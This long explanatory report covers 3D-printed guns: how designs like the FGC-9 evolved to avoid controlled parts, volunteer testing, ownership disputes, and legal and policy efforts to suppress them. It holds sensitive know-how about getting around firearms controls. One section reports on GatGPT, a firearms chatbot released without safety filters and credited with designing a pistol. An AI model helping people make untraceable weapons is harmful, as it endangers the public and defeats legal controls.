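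A rule of this kind has to specify which parts it covers so that people can obey it, but designers can use the same list as a set of problems to solve. JStark learned from his failed search which two parts kept him from getting a rifle, and his later design removed the need to buy either.

American sellers of unfinished frames can argue that they are obeying the law because their products stop just short of the legal definition. The builder of an FGC-9 in Europe breaks the law by making a listed part, the barrel, in full, but does so in private. A better definition can cover unfinished frames, but it does little about the European builder, whose barrel the law already covers.

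In 2022, the United States tried a better definition with an ATF rule that extended the term "frame or receiver" to some unfinished parts and kits. The rule required their sellers to get licences, add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in March 2025, but according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), the justices considered only whether the ATF had the authority to issue it. Defense Distributed, which sells some of the products affected, went back to court with a gun rights group to argue that the rule was unconstitutional.

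In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, agreed with them. He held that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. To decide whether someone could "readily" finish a part, the ATF weighed eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, and could consider others. TechSpot reports that O'Connor found this left people guessing about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm.

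His ruling protects only Defense Distributed and members of the gun rights group, and covers only some of the company's products. The gun control group Everytown called it "egregiously wrong" and expected the government to appeal. The dispute shows why it is hard to fix a list that people have learned to design around. A flexible definition is harder to work around than a precise one, but it also makes it harder for honest people to know what is legal.

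The European Union's newer regulation on gun imports and exports also covers "semi-finished essential components" as well as finished ones. This should help at the border with goods that are recognisable as unfinished gun parts. It cannot help much with the FGC-9, because its builder starts from goods with many innocent uses. Adding those goods to the list would require licences for a great deal of ordinary trade.

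The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in February, instead keeps the existing list of components and adds criminal offences. EU law currently determines which gun-making is illegal but lets member states decide what is a crime. The proposal would require every participating state to criminalise unauthorised manufacture, including printing at home, with a maximum sentence of at least eight years. It would also criminalise creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing a gun design file without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of at least two years.

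The proposal is not yet law. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed their position for talks with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Combating firearms trafficking* (2026). Europa Press' *Los 27 quieren que la compra y difusión de planos* (2026) reported that ministers want prison sentences for buying and spreading the blueprints. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reported that the existing rules on lawful ownership and manufacture would not change.

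Targeting files makes sense if controls on parts no longer stop a determined builder. It also brings governments back to the problem they had with the Liberator. The European Commission concedes that a file "rapidly becomes uncontrollable" once someone shares it online. Its proposal therefore treats public distribution more severely than private possession in one respect. A person could be guilty of distribution through serious negligence, without intending harm.

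It is much less clear how many people have used designs like the FGC-9 to get around European controls. The Commission describes guns made from digital files as an increasingly important source for organised crime and terrorism. But its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind proposed laws, rejected the first version of the impact assessment in May 2025. Among other faults, the board found that the Commission had not backed up its claims about offenders exploiting gaps in the rules. It approved a revised version that November, with reservations, and still thought the description of the problem lacked some data.

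## How designs are reused, tested and owned

Whether suppression slowed the improvement of printed guns depends on what counts as an improvement, and a design can improve in at least four ways.

- It can become more reliable, so that the gun fires when it should, lasts longer and is less likely to injure the shooter.
- It can become easier to make, so that the builder needs less skill, time or equipment.
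- It can depend less on controlled parts, so that the builder has fewer to obtain from the licensed trade.
- It can fit local law or supply better, by suiting what people in one place may lawfully own or can easily buy.

These aims often conflict. A factory barrel probably makes a printed gun more reliable and certainly saves the builder work, but a German without a licence cannot buy one. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, described the resulting dispute in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printed Gunfight*. Many American projects combine printed parts with a kit of factory parts, and designers elsewhere object that people outside the United States cannot get the kits. Whether a new release is progress can therefore depend on where the builder lives.

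Claims that printed guns are getting better usually concern only one or two of the four. For Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a reporter assembled a pistol and a rifle in Alexander Holladay's workshop in an afternoon, and concluded that most people could do the same. This is decent evidence that such guns are easy to make, although Holladay, whose website tests and reviews designs, supervised the work. It is no evidence of independence, because the metal parts came from online shops, and only weak evidence of reliability, because the pistol's magazine slipped out at the range and Holladay said the gun needed more gunsmithing.

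Guns can also get easier to make without anyone improving a design. David Carpenter, who founded a company that sells small metal parts for printed pistol frames, told Reason that sales had grown from three or four orders a day to thousands a month. He believes every kit ends up in a printed gun, though he can't know that. His business depends on the designers, but his sales could keep growing without any change to their files.

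### From Luty to the FGC-9 and its derivatives

The FGC-9's ancestry shows how the kinds of improvement come apart.

| Date | Design | Maker | Main improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Home-made submachine gun, published as a protest | Philip Luty, in Britain | Independence from controlled parts |
| About 2016 | Shuty | Derwood, a pseudonymous designer | Ease of making |
| March 2020 | FGC-9 | JStark1809, with others in Deterrence Dispensed | Independence from controlled parts, and ease of making |
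| April 2021 | FGC-9 Mk II | JStark1809 and at least two others | Ease of making, and less reliance on bought gun parts |
| 2022 to 2024 | Various derivatives | Mostly pseudonymous designers | Mainly fit to local law or supply |

Derwood's Shuty was much easier to make than Luty's gun, which demanded a lot of skill, but it needed factory gun parts. Luty's design was nearly 20 years older and needed nothing from the licensed trade, so the Shuty was worse on the measure that matters most in Europe. JStark combined Luty's independence from the trade with Derwood's ease of making.

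Only some of this borrowing involves reusing files. Luty published on paper, so later designers could take up his aims and follow his example but could not edit his design on a computer. The FGC-9 derives much more directly from the Shuty, because JStark started with that printed gun and changed it.

Know-how also passed between groups. A FOSSCAD member publicised a technique that Deterrence Dispensed, a newer network, later adopted and that became important to its work. This is better evidence of distributed improvement than the number of copies of any file, because it shows one community building on another's work. An organisation that kept its methods to itself could have lost them when it closed.

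The dates partly support the claim that improvement did not depend on Defense Distributed. Derwood's gun appeared while the State Department's demand still kept Wilson's organisation from posting files, so at least one designer made real progress without it. But this history works backwards from a famous gun and leaves out abandoned projects, which might show how many efforts stalled after 2013 for lack of money, advice or a place to meet.

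The revised FGC-9 came out only 13 months after the original. Much of the work came from the network that had made the first version, and JStark led both versions, so the speed is weak evidence of distributed improvement. A small team that remembers why it made each choice can revise its own design quickly, while strangers working only from the files would probably have taken longer.

The later derivatives are evidence that the work spread further. Designers adapted the gun to the ammunition or ordinary goods available locally. In 2024 a pseudonymous designer in Brazil released a carbine with the same aims as the FGC-9 but a largely new design. Designing a gun takes more understanding than adapting a working one, so the Brazilian carbine is stronger evidence than the derivatives that the ability to design had spread beyond the original circle.

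### Testing by volunteers

When British testers' copies of the Liberator failed, its designer, Cody Wilson, blamed how the testers had built them. A manufacturer can avoid this kind of dispute by inspecting each gun before selling it, but a designer who only publishes files never sees the finished guns. Each person who buys a cheap printer to make them is in effect a new manufacturer whose work is untested.

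Deterrence Dispensed and The Gatalog have recruited volunteers to build designs before release. The designer shares an unfinished version, and the volunteers report what went wrong. The designer then changes the files or the instructions and asks them to try again, until the design seems ready.

Volunteer builders can find problems that the designer would miss. Designers may know their own guns so well that they correct a mistake without noticing that the instructions never mentioned it, while a volunteer working from the guide alone will make the mistake. Ten volunteers with different printers also show whether a design works only on the designer's machine.

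Volunteer testing is a poor way to measure how reliable a gun is. Testers choose themselves and are probably more skilled and patient than the average builder. They fire different numbers of rounds and may not agree on what counts as a failure. A design that passes has worked for several enthusiasts, but its failure rate is still unknown.

Volunteers also write and translate the guides that beginners rely on. For a reader in another country, a translation may do more to make the gun buildable than further design work would. Translating also needs no engineering skill, so it is one of the easier tasks to spread among many people.

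Feedback continues after release, when far more people build the gun than tested it. Americans can report problems most openly, since most of them may lawfully make a gun at home. A German who reports that a home-made barrel has failed is admitting a crime, even under a pseudonym. The FGC-9's intended users therefore had the strongest reasons to keep quiet, and its designers may have learned more about how it performed for Americans than for the Europeans it was designed for. The same bias affects any outside estimate of how well the gun works.

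Research on lawful open-source hardware suggests that this mixture of private work and public release is fairly ordinary. In *How Participative Is Open Source Hardware?* (2018), Jérémy Bonvoisin and colleagues used the online records of 105 projects to study how openly people developed physical products and how they divided the work. The projects ranged from public to private development, and some were much more centralised than others. Letting anyone contribute at any time, which is how many people imagine open source, was only one of the arrangements they found.

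Deterrence Dispensed would fall somewhere in the middle of that range, because it tested designs among members and then released the results to everybody. The comparison is limited, since Bonvoisin and colleagues studied projects that left a public record of who changed what. Gun designers work largely in chats, under names they sometimes abandon, so nobody can use the same method to measure how they divide the work.

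### Credit and payment

Credit is hard to settle without a record. Enthusiasts have argued over how much of the FGC-9 belongs to Derwood, whose earlier Shuty was its starting point. JStark's defenders can reply that the FGC-9 removed the Shuty's dependence on controlled parts.

Both points seem correct. Derwood deserves much of the credit for making a gun of this kind printable, while JStark and his collaborators deserve it for independence and for the guide. The argument lasts because people expect "who designed the FGC-9?" to have one answer, and because reputation is most of what a pseudonymous designer gets from a free release.

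Money has caused more serious problems. In August 2018 Wilson announced that Americans could buy his files for whatever price they chose (Reints, 2018, *3D-Printed Gun Maker to Sell Blueprints Online, Despite Lawsuits*). He said that the money was not important to him and that he would be content to run "the iTunes of downloadable guns". By 2024, DEFCAD charged members at least $60 a year and admitted only American citizens and residents, according to Basra, whereas the Gatalog was free.

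Members of The Gatalog say Wilson makes money from work other people gave away. In January 2024, John Elik, known as Ivan the Troll, accused him of stealing as much of it as he could. Others accuse DEFCAD of collecting too much personal information from its members and letting some of it leak. Wilson denies both. The privacy concern is understandable even if nothing leaked, because a service that checks residence and takes payment must collect more information about its users than one that allows anonymous downloads.

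Wilson answers that his rivals want money too. He posted a screenshot of a $2,500 payment to a company owned by a director or officer of the Gatalog Foundation, and Basra reports Wilson's claim that one of the directors had demanded payment before DEFCAD could share the FGC-9. Defense Distributed's lawyers later made the accusation in court papers. Bearing Arms' *The Insane Story of Luigi Mangione's Alleged Gun, 3D Printer Files* (2025) quotes them alleging that Elik had used threats of economic harm and public criticism to extract payments, starting on 29 April 2021.

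The extortion claim comes from a competitor in the middle of a lawsuit, and a screenshot of a payment does not show the reason for it. JStark had released the FGC-9's files for free the year before, so Wilson could presumably have got them without paying anyone. If the payment is genuine, he may have been paying for permission, for the designers' goodwill or to avoid a public fight. Designers can still sell these things even though anyone can copy their files.

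### Everytown's trademark suit

Two designers provoked the next dispute by mocking Everytown, the gun control group. One named a printable magazine after it, and the other put its logo on a design. The files appeared on DEFCAD and in an account run by The Gatalog. Everytown sued DEFCAD, The Gatalog and the designers.

Basra calls this a copyright claim. Bloomberg Law's *Everytown Settles Trademark Dispute With 3-D Gun Distributors* (2023) describes it as a suit under federal and New York trademark law, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. This description is more specific and fits the facts better. Copyright protects creative work from copying, while a trademark protects a name or symbol that identifies the source of a product. Everytown had not designed any guns, but complained that the defendants had put its marks on printable gun parts and posted pictures of the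 results.

The parties had settled by March 2023, and the defendants agreed to remove the disputed files from both platforms. The suit did not depend on whether anyone can own a gun design, so the settlement left that question open. In principle, a designer could have removed the name and logo and kept the rest of the design.

Wilson's side and The Gatalog's had not yet fallen out completely. The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun rights organisation, paid for the defendants' lawyer at first, and then DEFCAD took over paying. Within about 18 months of the settlement, the foundation's president was suing DEFCAD.

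The case brought the Gatalog Foundation to light and left the designers with less secrecy. The magazine's designer, who called himself Freeman1337, appeared to boast online that he had given the lawyer a random person's address as his own, and others in the movement criticised him for putting a stranger at risk. Police later arrested a man over 59 receivers legally classed as machine guns. According to 3D Printing Industry, a platform run by Defense Distributed first reported that the man was Freeman1337.

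Veilleux-Lepage thinks lawsuits and arrests of this kind have made a secretive movement much easier for researchers to study. But Everytown's lawyers failed to connect Elik with the foundation, so he was not a named defendant. Basra later identified him from public sources.

### Larosiere's copyright suit

Matthew Larosiere, a lawyer and the foundation's president, sued Wilson, DEFCAD, Defense Distributed and a related company in a Florida federal court in September 2024. He says they copied at least seven of his designs, along with photographs and written instructions, and sold access to them through DEFCAD and on USB drives. He wants compensation and a court order to stop them. The suit is also an attempt to suppress publication, in this case by a member of the movement.

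The main legal question is whether a gun's design file is a creative work or a useful thing. American copyright law protects drawings, models and sculptures, but not the functional design of a "useful article" such as a lamp. It defines a useful article as something with a practical function beyond showing its own appearance or conveying information, which excludes a photograph of a lamp.

Wilson argues that the files describe working gun parts and that Larosiere made his design choices for practical reasons, so there is nothing creative for copyright to protect. Michael Weinberg, a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association, largely agrees. He told 3D Printing Industry that copyright in such files could indirectly extend copyright to functional objects, which are deliberately left to patent law.

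Larosiere answers that only a physical object can be a useful article. A computer model of a gun cannot fire, and the law expressly protects technical drawings even though most of them show useful things. He says his demand is "always 'stop selling my drawing,'" and he does not claim that copyright lets him stop anyone from printing a gun.

Larosiere's argument is stronger than it may first appear. An engineer can own the copyright in a drawing of a bridge without owning the bridge's design, and he is asking for much the same thing. But a drawing only informs the people who build the bridge, whereas a printer can make a part directly from a design file. If anyone may print the gun but nobody may pass on the file without permission, Larosiere has much of the practical control over the object that copyright is supposed to withhold. That is a good reason for Weinberg's worry, although it doesn't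 settle how a court should read the statute.

The two sides also disagree about a Supreme Court decision on cheerleading uniforms, *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*. The court held that copyright can protect artistic features of a useful article if they could exist separately from it. Wilson relies on the decision because very little of a receiver would qualify for protection. He accuses Larosiere of hiding five tiny pieces of text or artwork in the designs so that they would contain something that qualified. Larosiere thinks the decision is irrelevant because he does not consider the files useful articles.

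Inventors ordinarily protect a functional invention with a patent, but Larosiere has no patent on the disputed designs. Wilson says he could not get one now because he gave most of his work away. American law generally gives inventors a year to apply after they first publish an invention, so a designer who releases files immediately and thinks about ownership later may miss the deadline.

Designers usually complain when nobody credits them, but Larosiere objects to being credited on DEFCAD because it ties him to Wilson, with whom he wants nothing to do. He complains that the site created profiles under designers' names, used his logo and made it look as though he had uploaded the files himself and allowed unlimited derivatives. Wilson says that DEFCAD works partly as an encyclopedia and records who made each file.

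Wilson's legal positions are hard to reconcile. In New Jersey, Defense Distributed has argued for years that its code deserves protection as speech. A federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 that code can qualify, but that the organisation had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In Florida, the same organisation argues that gun files are functional.

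Wilson's positions in the two cases are compatible, strictly speaking, because free speech can cover plain instructions that copyright does not. But evidence that a designer made every choice for practical reasons would help him in Florida and hurt him in New Jersey. The Gatalog's members can more easily keep their arguments consistent, because Larosiere calls the files drawings when he sues Wilson, and Holladay calls them sculptures when he defends himself against California.

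The defendants agreed to take down the disputed pictures and text while the case went on, though Larosiere says they missed some. The suit has grown far beyond copyright. In its counterclaim, filed on 27 December 2024, Defense Distributed called The Gatalog a racketeering enterprise. Christensen reported that it also tied the group to the killing of Brian Thompson earlier that month by alleging that a "black-market operator" in Florida had provided the files for the gun.

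Designers told Reason that Wilson's liability could reach $37.5 billion, but that figure is not a reliable forecast. If a copyright owner chooses fixed damages instead of proving a loss, American law allows at most $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, or about $1 million for seven designs. Photographs and documents could add to that, but reaching billions would require counting something far more numerous, such as individual downloads.

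The dispute was still in court in 2026. Justia's docket page *Defense Distributed, et al v. John Elik, et al* (2026) records an appeal that reached the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit on 27 April. The party names suggest that the appeal may be about the counterclaims, since Elik, Holladay and several others appear as defendants and Larosiere's original suit was against Wilson's side. If so, a decision might leave the question of copyright in gun files unresolved.

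### Whether this is open source

People in the movement often call their work open source. The Open Source Hardware Association uses the term for hardware whose design anyone can study, change, distribute, make and sell. Both camps fall short of that standard, in nearly opposite ways.

DEFCAD releases its files under open-source licences, which let people modify them and post them elsewhere. The usual open-source rules allow charging for a copy, because they cover what people may do with a design once they have it. But DEFCAD admits only American citizens and residents, so most of the world cannot lawfully get the files from it. The licence partly offsets this by permitting one paying member to share a file with everybody else.

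The Gatalog gives its files to anyone for free. Larosiere, however, objects to other people selling his designs and to DEFCAD's suggestion that he allows unrestricted derivatives. A design that people may download but may not sell or freely adapt is free of charge but not open source. Larosiere is suing over his own work, and other designers at The Gatalog may be happy to let anyone use theirs.

Wilson says he chose open licences for political reasons. In a paper attacking Larosiere's suit, he wrote that they "frustrate state and world government attempts to control 3D gun files". If anyone may republish a file, a government that stops one publisher still has to stop the others. Copyright, by contrast, leaves one person with the right to demand that copies be taken down. Wilson compares registering a gun file with registering a gun, which he regards as the first step towards confiscation.

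Wilson's argument is reasonable, but it also suits him, because he sells access to other people's files. It may make little difference in practice. Wilson says that most open hardware licences are unenforceable because copyright never covered the objects, and a copyright notice is unlikely to deter a pseudonymous designer in a country where making the gun is a crime. Ownership claims work mainly against people who, like Wilson, have a company, a website and an address.

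The term "open source" is also inexact because open-source software comes with the code its programmers work on, and often with a history of their changes. A finished design file may be easy to print but hard to alter, and it seldom includes such a history. It would be more accurate to say that people in these networks share finished designs widely, reuse one another's work with or without permission, and keep much of the development among themselves.

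### A handgun credited to an AI system

In October 2026 Wilson announced what he called "the first AI-made gun", a small-calibre printed pistol named the WASP, and credited the design to an AI system called GatGPT. Defense Distributed had already used that name for a firearms chatbot it released in September 2023 without the usual safety filters, according to OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023).

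When Wilson demonstrated the WASP to a journalist from The Verge, it misfired once and then fired twice, according to Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*, which also relied on The Verge, described the gun as a very simple single-shot weapon that closely resembled the Liberator.

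Measured against the four kinds of improvement, the WASP is a small achievement. Three attempts show almost nothing about its reliability except that it can fail. As a single-shot pistol, it does much less than the FGC-9 did six years earlier. Nothing in the demonstration suggested that it was easier to make or better suited to places with strict laws.

Wilson's larger claim is that he has made "an AI that can generate guns". Reporters disagreed about how seriously to take it. Landymore (2026), in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like*, treated the system as a gun generator that had produced a working handgun. Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, opened by remarking that AI attracts grifters.

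One working pistol is not enough to establish that AI can design guns, particularly when it looks so much like one Wilson had already published. Better evidence would be several different guns, tested by people outside Defense Distributed, with a clear account of how much humans contributed. Life.ru said the AI helped with the design, which is a weaker claim than Wilson's. Dismissing the idea because the first example is crude would be just as unwise, since the Liberator was crude too.

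If the claim holds up, the argument over ownership will be harder to settle. Wilson's system reportedly learned from DEFCAD's library, and Larosiere says DEFCAD had no right to some of the files in it. A designer can compare two guns and argue that one is derived from the other, but when a system has learned from a whole library, it may be impossible to say whose work a new design came from.

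## What happened after each attempt to stop publication

Since 2013, governments, companies and police have repeatedly acted against people who publish designs for printed guns. The table lists the main cases in order. Police arrested Wilson over a sexual offence and a New York administrator over guns he allegedly had. Neither arrest was an attempt to stop publication, but both took somebody away from the work.

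| Date | Target | What stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Defense Distributed | Its online publishing, for about five years | Modified pistols within about a week, and later FOSSCAD |
| July and August 2018 | The release of files on DEFCAD | Free public posting by Defense Distributed | Sales to Americans the same month |
| September 2018 | Wilson, on an unrelated charge | His planned meeting with JStark | The name Deterrence Dispensed, about five months later |
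| 2019 to early 2021 | Deterrence Dispensed's accounts | Its use of several platforms | Accounts elsewhere, and the revised FGC-9 in April 2021 |
| June 2021 | JStark | His design work, since he died within days | Other designers' derivatives, from 2022 |
| November 2024 | An administrator in New York | Presumably his work for the network | A larger catalogue by January 2026 |
| February 2026 | The Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPEW LLC and three men | Holladay's new releases, by his own account | A federal countersuit five days later |

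The last column shows only the order of events. Some of these things would have happened anyway.

### The 2013 demand

Defense Distributed stopped publishing in 2013, as the State Department had asked, but other people took up the Liberator's files and were modifying the pistol within about a week.

Those first changes, made a week after the pistol's release, show only that the file was easy to edit. Replacing an organisation takes longer, and nobody recorded when FOSSCAD became good enough to do it.

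Wilson sued the State Department in 2015, two years after its letter, with backing from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, according to Liberty News Now's *3D Printed Gun Designer Files Lawsuit* (2015). He lost his bid to publish while the case continued, so the letter kept the best-known publisher from releasing designs until 2018, at very little cost to the government.

### The 2018 court order and Wilson's arrest

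In 2018 the federal government dropped its opposition to publication and settled with Defense Distributed, giving it permission to publish the files. Wilson planned to post them on 1 August. In July, Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued on behalf of several states and the District of Columbia to block the settlement. *3D-Printed Gun Downloads Halted by U.S. District Judge* (Fleishman, 2018) reported on 31 July that a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, had granted a temporary restraining order.

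Defense Distributed had released files before the planned date, and people had already downloaded them when the judge issued the order, according to *A judge has stopped the plan to post 3D-printed gun blueprints online*, a news report on the ruling. The organisation claimed in a notice on its site that it had legally placed the files in the public domain.

Judge Lasnik extended the ban on 27 August 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren't Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules*). He found that the government may have broken federal law by allowing publication, SCVNews reported. Wilson began selling the files to Americans that month. DEFCAD later limited membership to American citizens and residents, probably because of this dispute, since the federal controls concerned exports.

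The federal government later tried a second time to let such files go online. The Washington State Attorney General announced that another judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, had blocked that attempt too. His injunction came at about the time JStark released the FGC-9. It did not affect that release, because the states were disputing what the federal government could permit, and JStark had never asked for its permission.

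The events of 2018 had a larger effect on how people organised. According to Basra, DEFCAD's long outages and Wilson's arrest that September left supporters of printed guns "in limbo". They had no reliable site, and the movement's best-known figure was in custody in Taiwan. JStark was gathering his first collaborators around this time, and he later described their group as picking up where Defense Distributed had left off.

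Suppression therefore helped to change who published the designs. Before 2018, the most prominent publisher was an organisation with a public leader, an office and lawyers. The new publishers were a chat group whose members mostly did not know each other's names. A court can order an organisation to stop and punish its leader for disobeying, but to do the same to a pseudonymous group, it must first identify the members.

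Basra's source for the "limbo" is a March 2019 podcast on which JStark was promoting the new group, so he may have exaggerated the gap it filled. The dates fit his account, but the court order and the arrest came less than two months apart, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

DEFCAD, the movement's old centre, also survived. In September 2019 a Texas court sentenced Wilson to seven years' probation, with monitoring software on his internet devices, but DEFCAD came back and became the new network's rival. By then, a government that closed one would have left the other running.

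### Account bans and Keybase

Mainstream social networks suspended Deterrence Dispensed during 2019, soon after the group took its name. Members moved to other services, including Tumblr, which later removed them too. Keybase, an encrypted chat service, became their main platform, and the group was at one time the sixth most popular team there. Zoom bought Keybase in 2020, and early in 2021 Keybase banned groups that shared gun designs.

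The group moved its chat again. It released the revised FGC-9 in April 2021, two or three months after the ban. Its membership was many times larger in 2023 than in 2019.

The April release shows that the ban did not stop the network from publishing. It is weaker evidence that the ban did not disrupt design work, because the designers had presumably done most of the work on the revised gun before they lost Keybase. A small team whose members already know each other can also agree on a new place to talk within a day.

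Each move probably affected new and occasional members most, because some may never have found the new chat. Beginners' questions and the answers can disappear with an old chat. No published figures show how many members the group lost at each move, and later growth could hide a large loss because a popular documentary was bringing in new members at the time.

The companies also had narrower aims than a government would. They wanted the groups off their own services, and the bans achieved that.

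### The raid on JStark

In late June 2021 German police raided JStark's flat in Völklingen, a town near the French border, took him in for questioning and released him. Two days later he was found dead in a car outside his parents' home in Hannover.

The autopsy did not establish a cause of death. Der Spiegel, as summarised by Basra, reported that it ruled out suicide and foul play. The magazine suggested that a longstanding heart condition and the stress of the arrest might have led to cardiac arrest. Basra still considers suicide possible because of what JStark had written anonymously in his last months. German law does not require an inquiry when someone dies after contact with the police, so the cause may remain unknown.

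His death deprived the network of its most influential designer, a greater loss than any earlier act of suppression had caused. The network stayed active, and from 2022 other people released derivatives of his gun. They could do so partly because he had released the revised FGC-9 and its guide about two months before the raid, so much of what he knew was already written down. A raid in 2019, when he had announced the gun but not finished it, might have had a very different result.

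Nobody can say what he would have designed next. The best evidence that the wider movement could continue without him is the Brazilian carbine of 2024, which took about three years to appear.

JStark also became a martyr for the movement. Basra quotes a comment from March 2023 in which one member enjoyed watching him turn "into myth", from a friendly man on Keybase into something more than human. Another said that telling newcomers about him was a good way to interest them in printed guns. The police could hardly have foreseen this. A dead founder can be more useful to a cause than a living one, particularly while his worst opinions are still unknown, but it's impossible to say how many people joined because of JStark's martyrdom.

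### The arrest in New York

New York State Police announced on 27 November 2024 that they had arrested a man over more than 100 printed weapons. He was an administrator of Deterrence Dispensed and faced over 1,000 firearms charges.

The charges concerned guns rather than files. A person who runs a network's chat, tests its designs and keeps the resulting guns at home can break ordinary gun laws without publishing anything, and those laws are much easier to enforce than a ban on files. The case also shows a weakness in the idea that these networks have no centre, because their members have homes and many presumably keep guns there.

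His arrest is a poor test of whether the design work could continue, because administrators mainly look after the community. There is also little evidence about what followed. An analyst for California's attorney general downloaded the whole Gatalog collection in June 2024 and returned for the new designs in March 2025, but some of those may have appeared before the arrest. Holladay's later statement that he stopped publishing because of California's lawsuit is more helpful, because it implies that he, at least, was still publishing more than a year after the arrest.

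Within about a week, the killing of Brian Thompson had brought The Gatalog far more attention than the arrest did.

### California sues the Gatalog Foundation

California filed its suit in San Francisco on 6 February 2026 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites*, 2026). The state sued the foundation, CTRLPEW LLC, Holladay, Larosiere and Elik, and reserved places for up to 100 more defendants it could not yet name. This is standard practice in California, but it is particularly well suited to a network whose members use pseudonyms.

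The California Attorney General makes three claims.

- The defendants knowingly distributed "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in California who may not receive it. Since 2023, state law has allowed such files to go only to federally licensed gun manufacturers, soldiers on duty, police and forensic laboratories.
- They caused or helped other people to make guns illegally, or promoted it. This rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers reckless acts as well as deliberate ones.
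- By doing these things they also broke the state's general law against unfair business practices.

The first two claims carry penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the third up to $2,500. The state is also seeking the defendants' profits and a permanent order against further distribution. Holladay puts the possible penalties in the millions of dollars, which sounds plausible. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 150 designs once, the penalties under either of the first two claims could reach $3.75 million for each defendant, and counting downloads would produce a far larger sum.

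The size of the collection is central to the case. The analyst found over 200 files in June 2024 and over 240 in January 2026. Besides guns, the January 2026 collection included over a dozen designs for accessories that California bans, such as silencers, large magazines and devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Anyone could download the files without showing a licence or saying where they lived.

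The total grew from 200 to 240 files in under 19 months, or roughly two new files a month. This is a rough guess at how quickly new designs appeared, because both totals are rounded down and some files are only guides. Still, these are among the few counts of the network's output by an outsider who used the same method twice.

State agents also downloaded a pistol design in San Francisco, followed the instructions and had a working handgun in about one working day. The test helps the state's case by showing that the files work and that the defendants' collection could be accessed from California. It is weaker evidence that a beginner could do the same, because a supervisor from the state's firearms bureau assembled the gun.

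By the state's count, police in California recovered 26 ghost guns (guns without serial numbers) in 2015, and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. But the later figures include some conversion devices, and the state acknowledges that most ghost guns have historically come from kits and unfinished frames. San Francisco's police recovered hundreds of ghost guns between 2022 and 2025, and about 40 guns with printed parts. Printed guns are a small but possibly growing part of the problem there.

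To explain the growth, California argues that printed guns became more attractive once the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule on kits. If that is right, a successful restriction on one source of untraceable guns pushed some buyers towards another. The state offers no data on how many people switched.

The complaint also describes several other cases, including a 14-year-old boy in Santa Rosa whom police arrested for printing guns, but it does not trace his guns to The Gatalog's files. The weapon the state connects most directly to the defendants' collection is the pistol that killed Thompson.

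### Can California reach Florida?

The defendants California has located are in Florida, so the state has to show that they aimed their activities at Californians. Its evidence includes donations from people in California, stickers that make fun of the state's gun laws, and terms of service that list where Californian customers can complain.

In CTRLPEW LLC's amended complaint, Holladay replies that the stickers are political jokes and the terms are boilerplate. He is probably right that mocking a state's laws is not the same as doing business there. However, The Gatalog also offered a carbine with instructions that promised Californians a legal way to build it, and that promise is much harder to explain as a joke. California says printing this gun without a manufacturer's licence is illegal.

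A second difficulty is proving who runs what. Under another rule that took effect in January 2026, owning or managing a website can create a presumption against a person, who must then rebut it. This is likely to matter most for Holladay, who owns The Gatalog's website, according to Larosiere. Larosiere's claim that he has nothing to do with the site would help him more under this rule than before.

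Even if California won completely, it would still have the problem of enforcing the order. It has told the court that it may need internet providers and social media platforms to carry out an order, and the file-sharing platform that holds the collection is not a defendant. The draft order would also cover the defendants' "members, associates, affiliates" and anyone else who acts with them. Because the network has no clear boundary, a designer who had submitted only one file might not know whether the order applied.

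### The First Amendment countersuit

Holladay and CTRLPEW LLC sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, on 11 February, five days after the state's filing. The suit is a separate case in a federal court in Florida, although Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) calls it a countersuit. Larosiere, Elik and the foundation did not join it. The plaintiffs argued that California was using its laws to restrain speech nationwide before publication, according to AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026).

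The amended version of 1 May asks for less. The plaintiffs accept that the California case can go ahead and that California can enforce its laws within its borders, but they want the federal court to stop the two officials from applying those laws to publishing, reading and gun-making in Florida. The plaintiffs probably narrowed their request because federal courts are usually reluctant to interrupt a state's pending enforcement case.

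One of their main arguments is that a design file is not an instruction to a machine. A printer cannot use the file until the printer's owner runs it through separate software and makes a series of choices, a step California acknowledges in its court papers. Holladay compares the files to photographs, which people can open, turn around and admire.

This description of the technology is accurate, but it may not help his argument much. The California law expressly covers digital models, whether or not they contain commands for a printer. Holladay also concedes that some of the packages include recommended settings and assembly instructions. A written guide is speech in the ordinary sense, so the harder question is whether a state may restrict speech that helps people make a gun illegally.

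NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an older encryption case in which federal appeals judges treated rules on source code as rules on speech. NRA-ILA admits that the full court then agreed to rehear the case, and that the government changed its rules before the court could decide. The ruling is therefore a useful argument for Holladay but a weak precedent.

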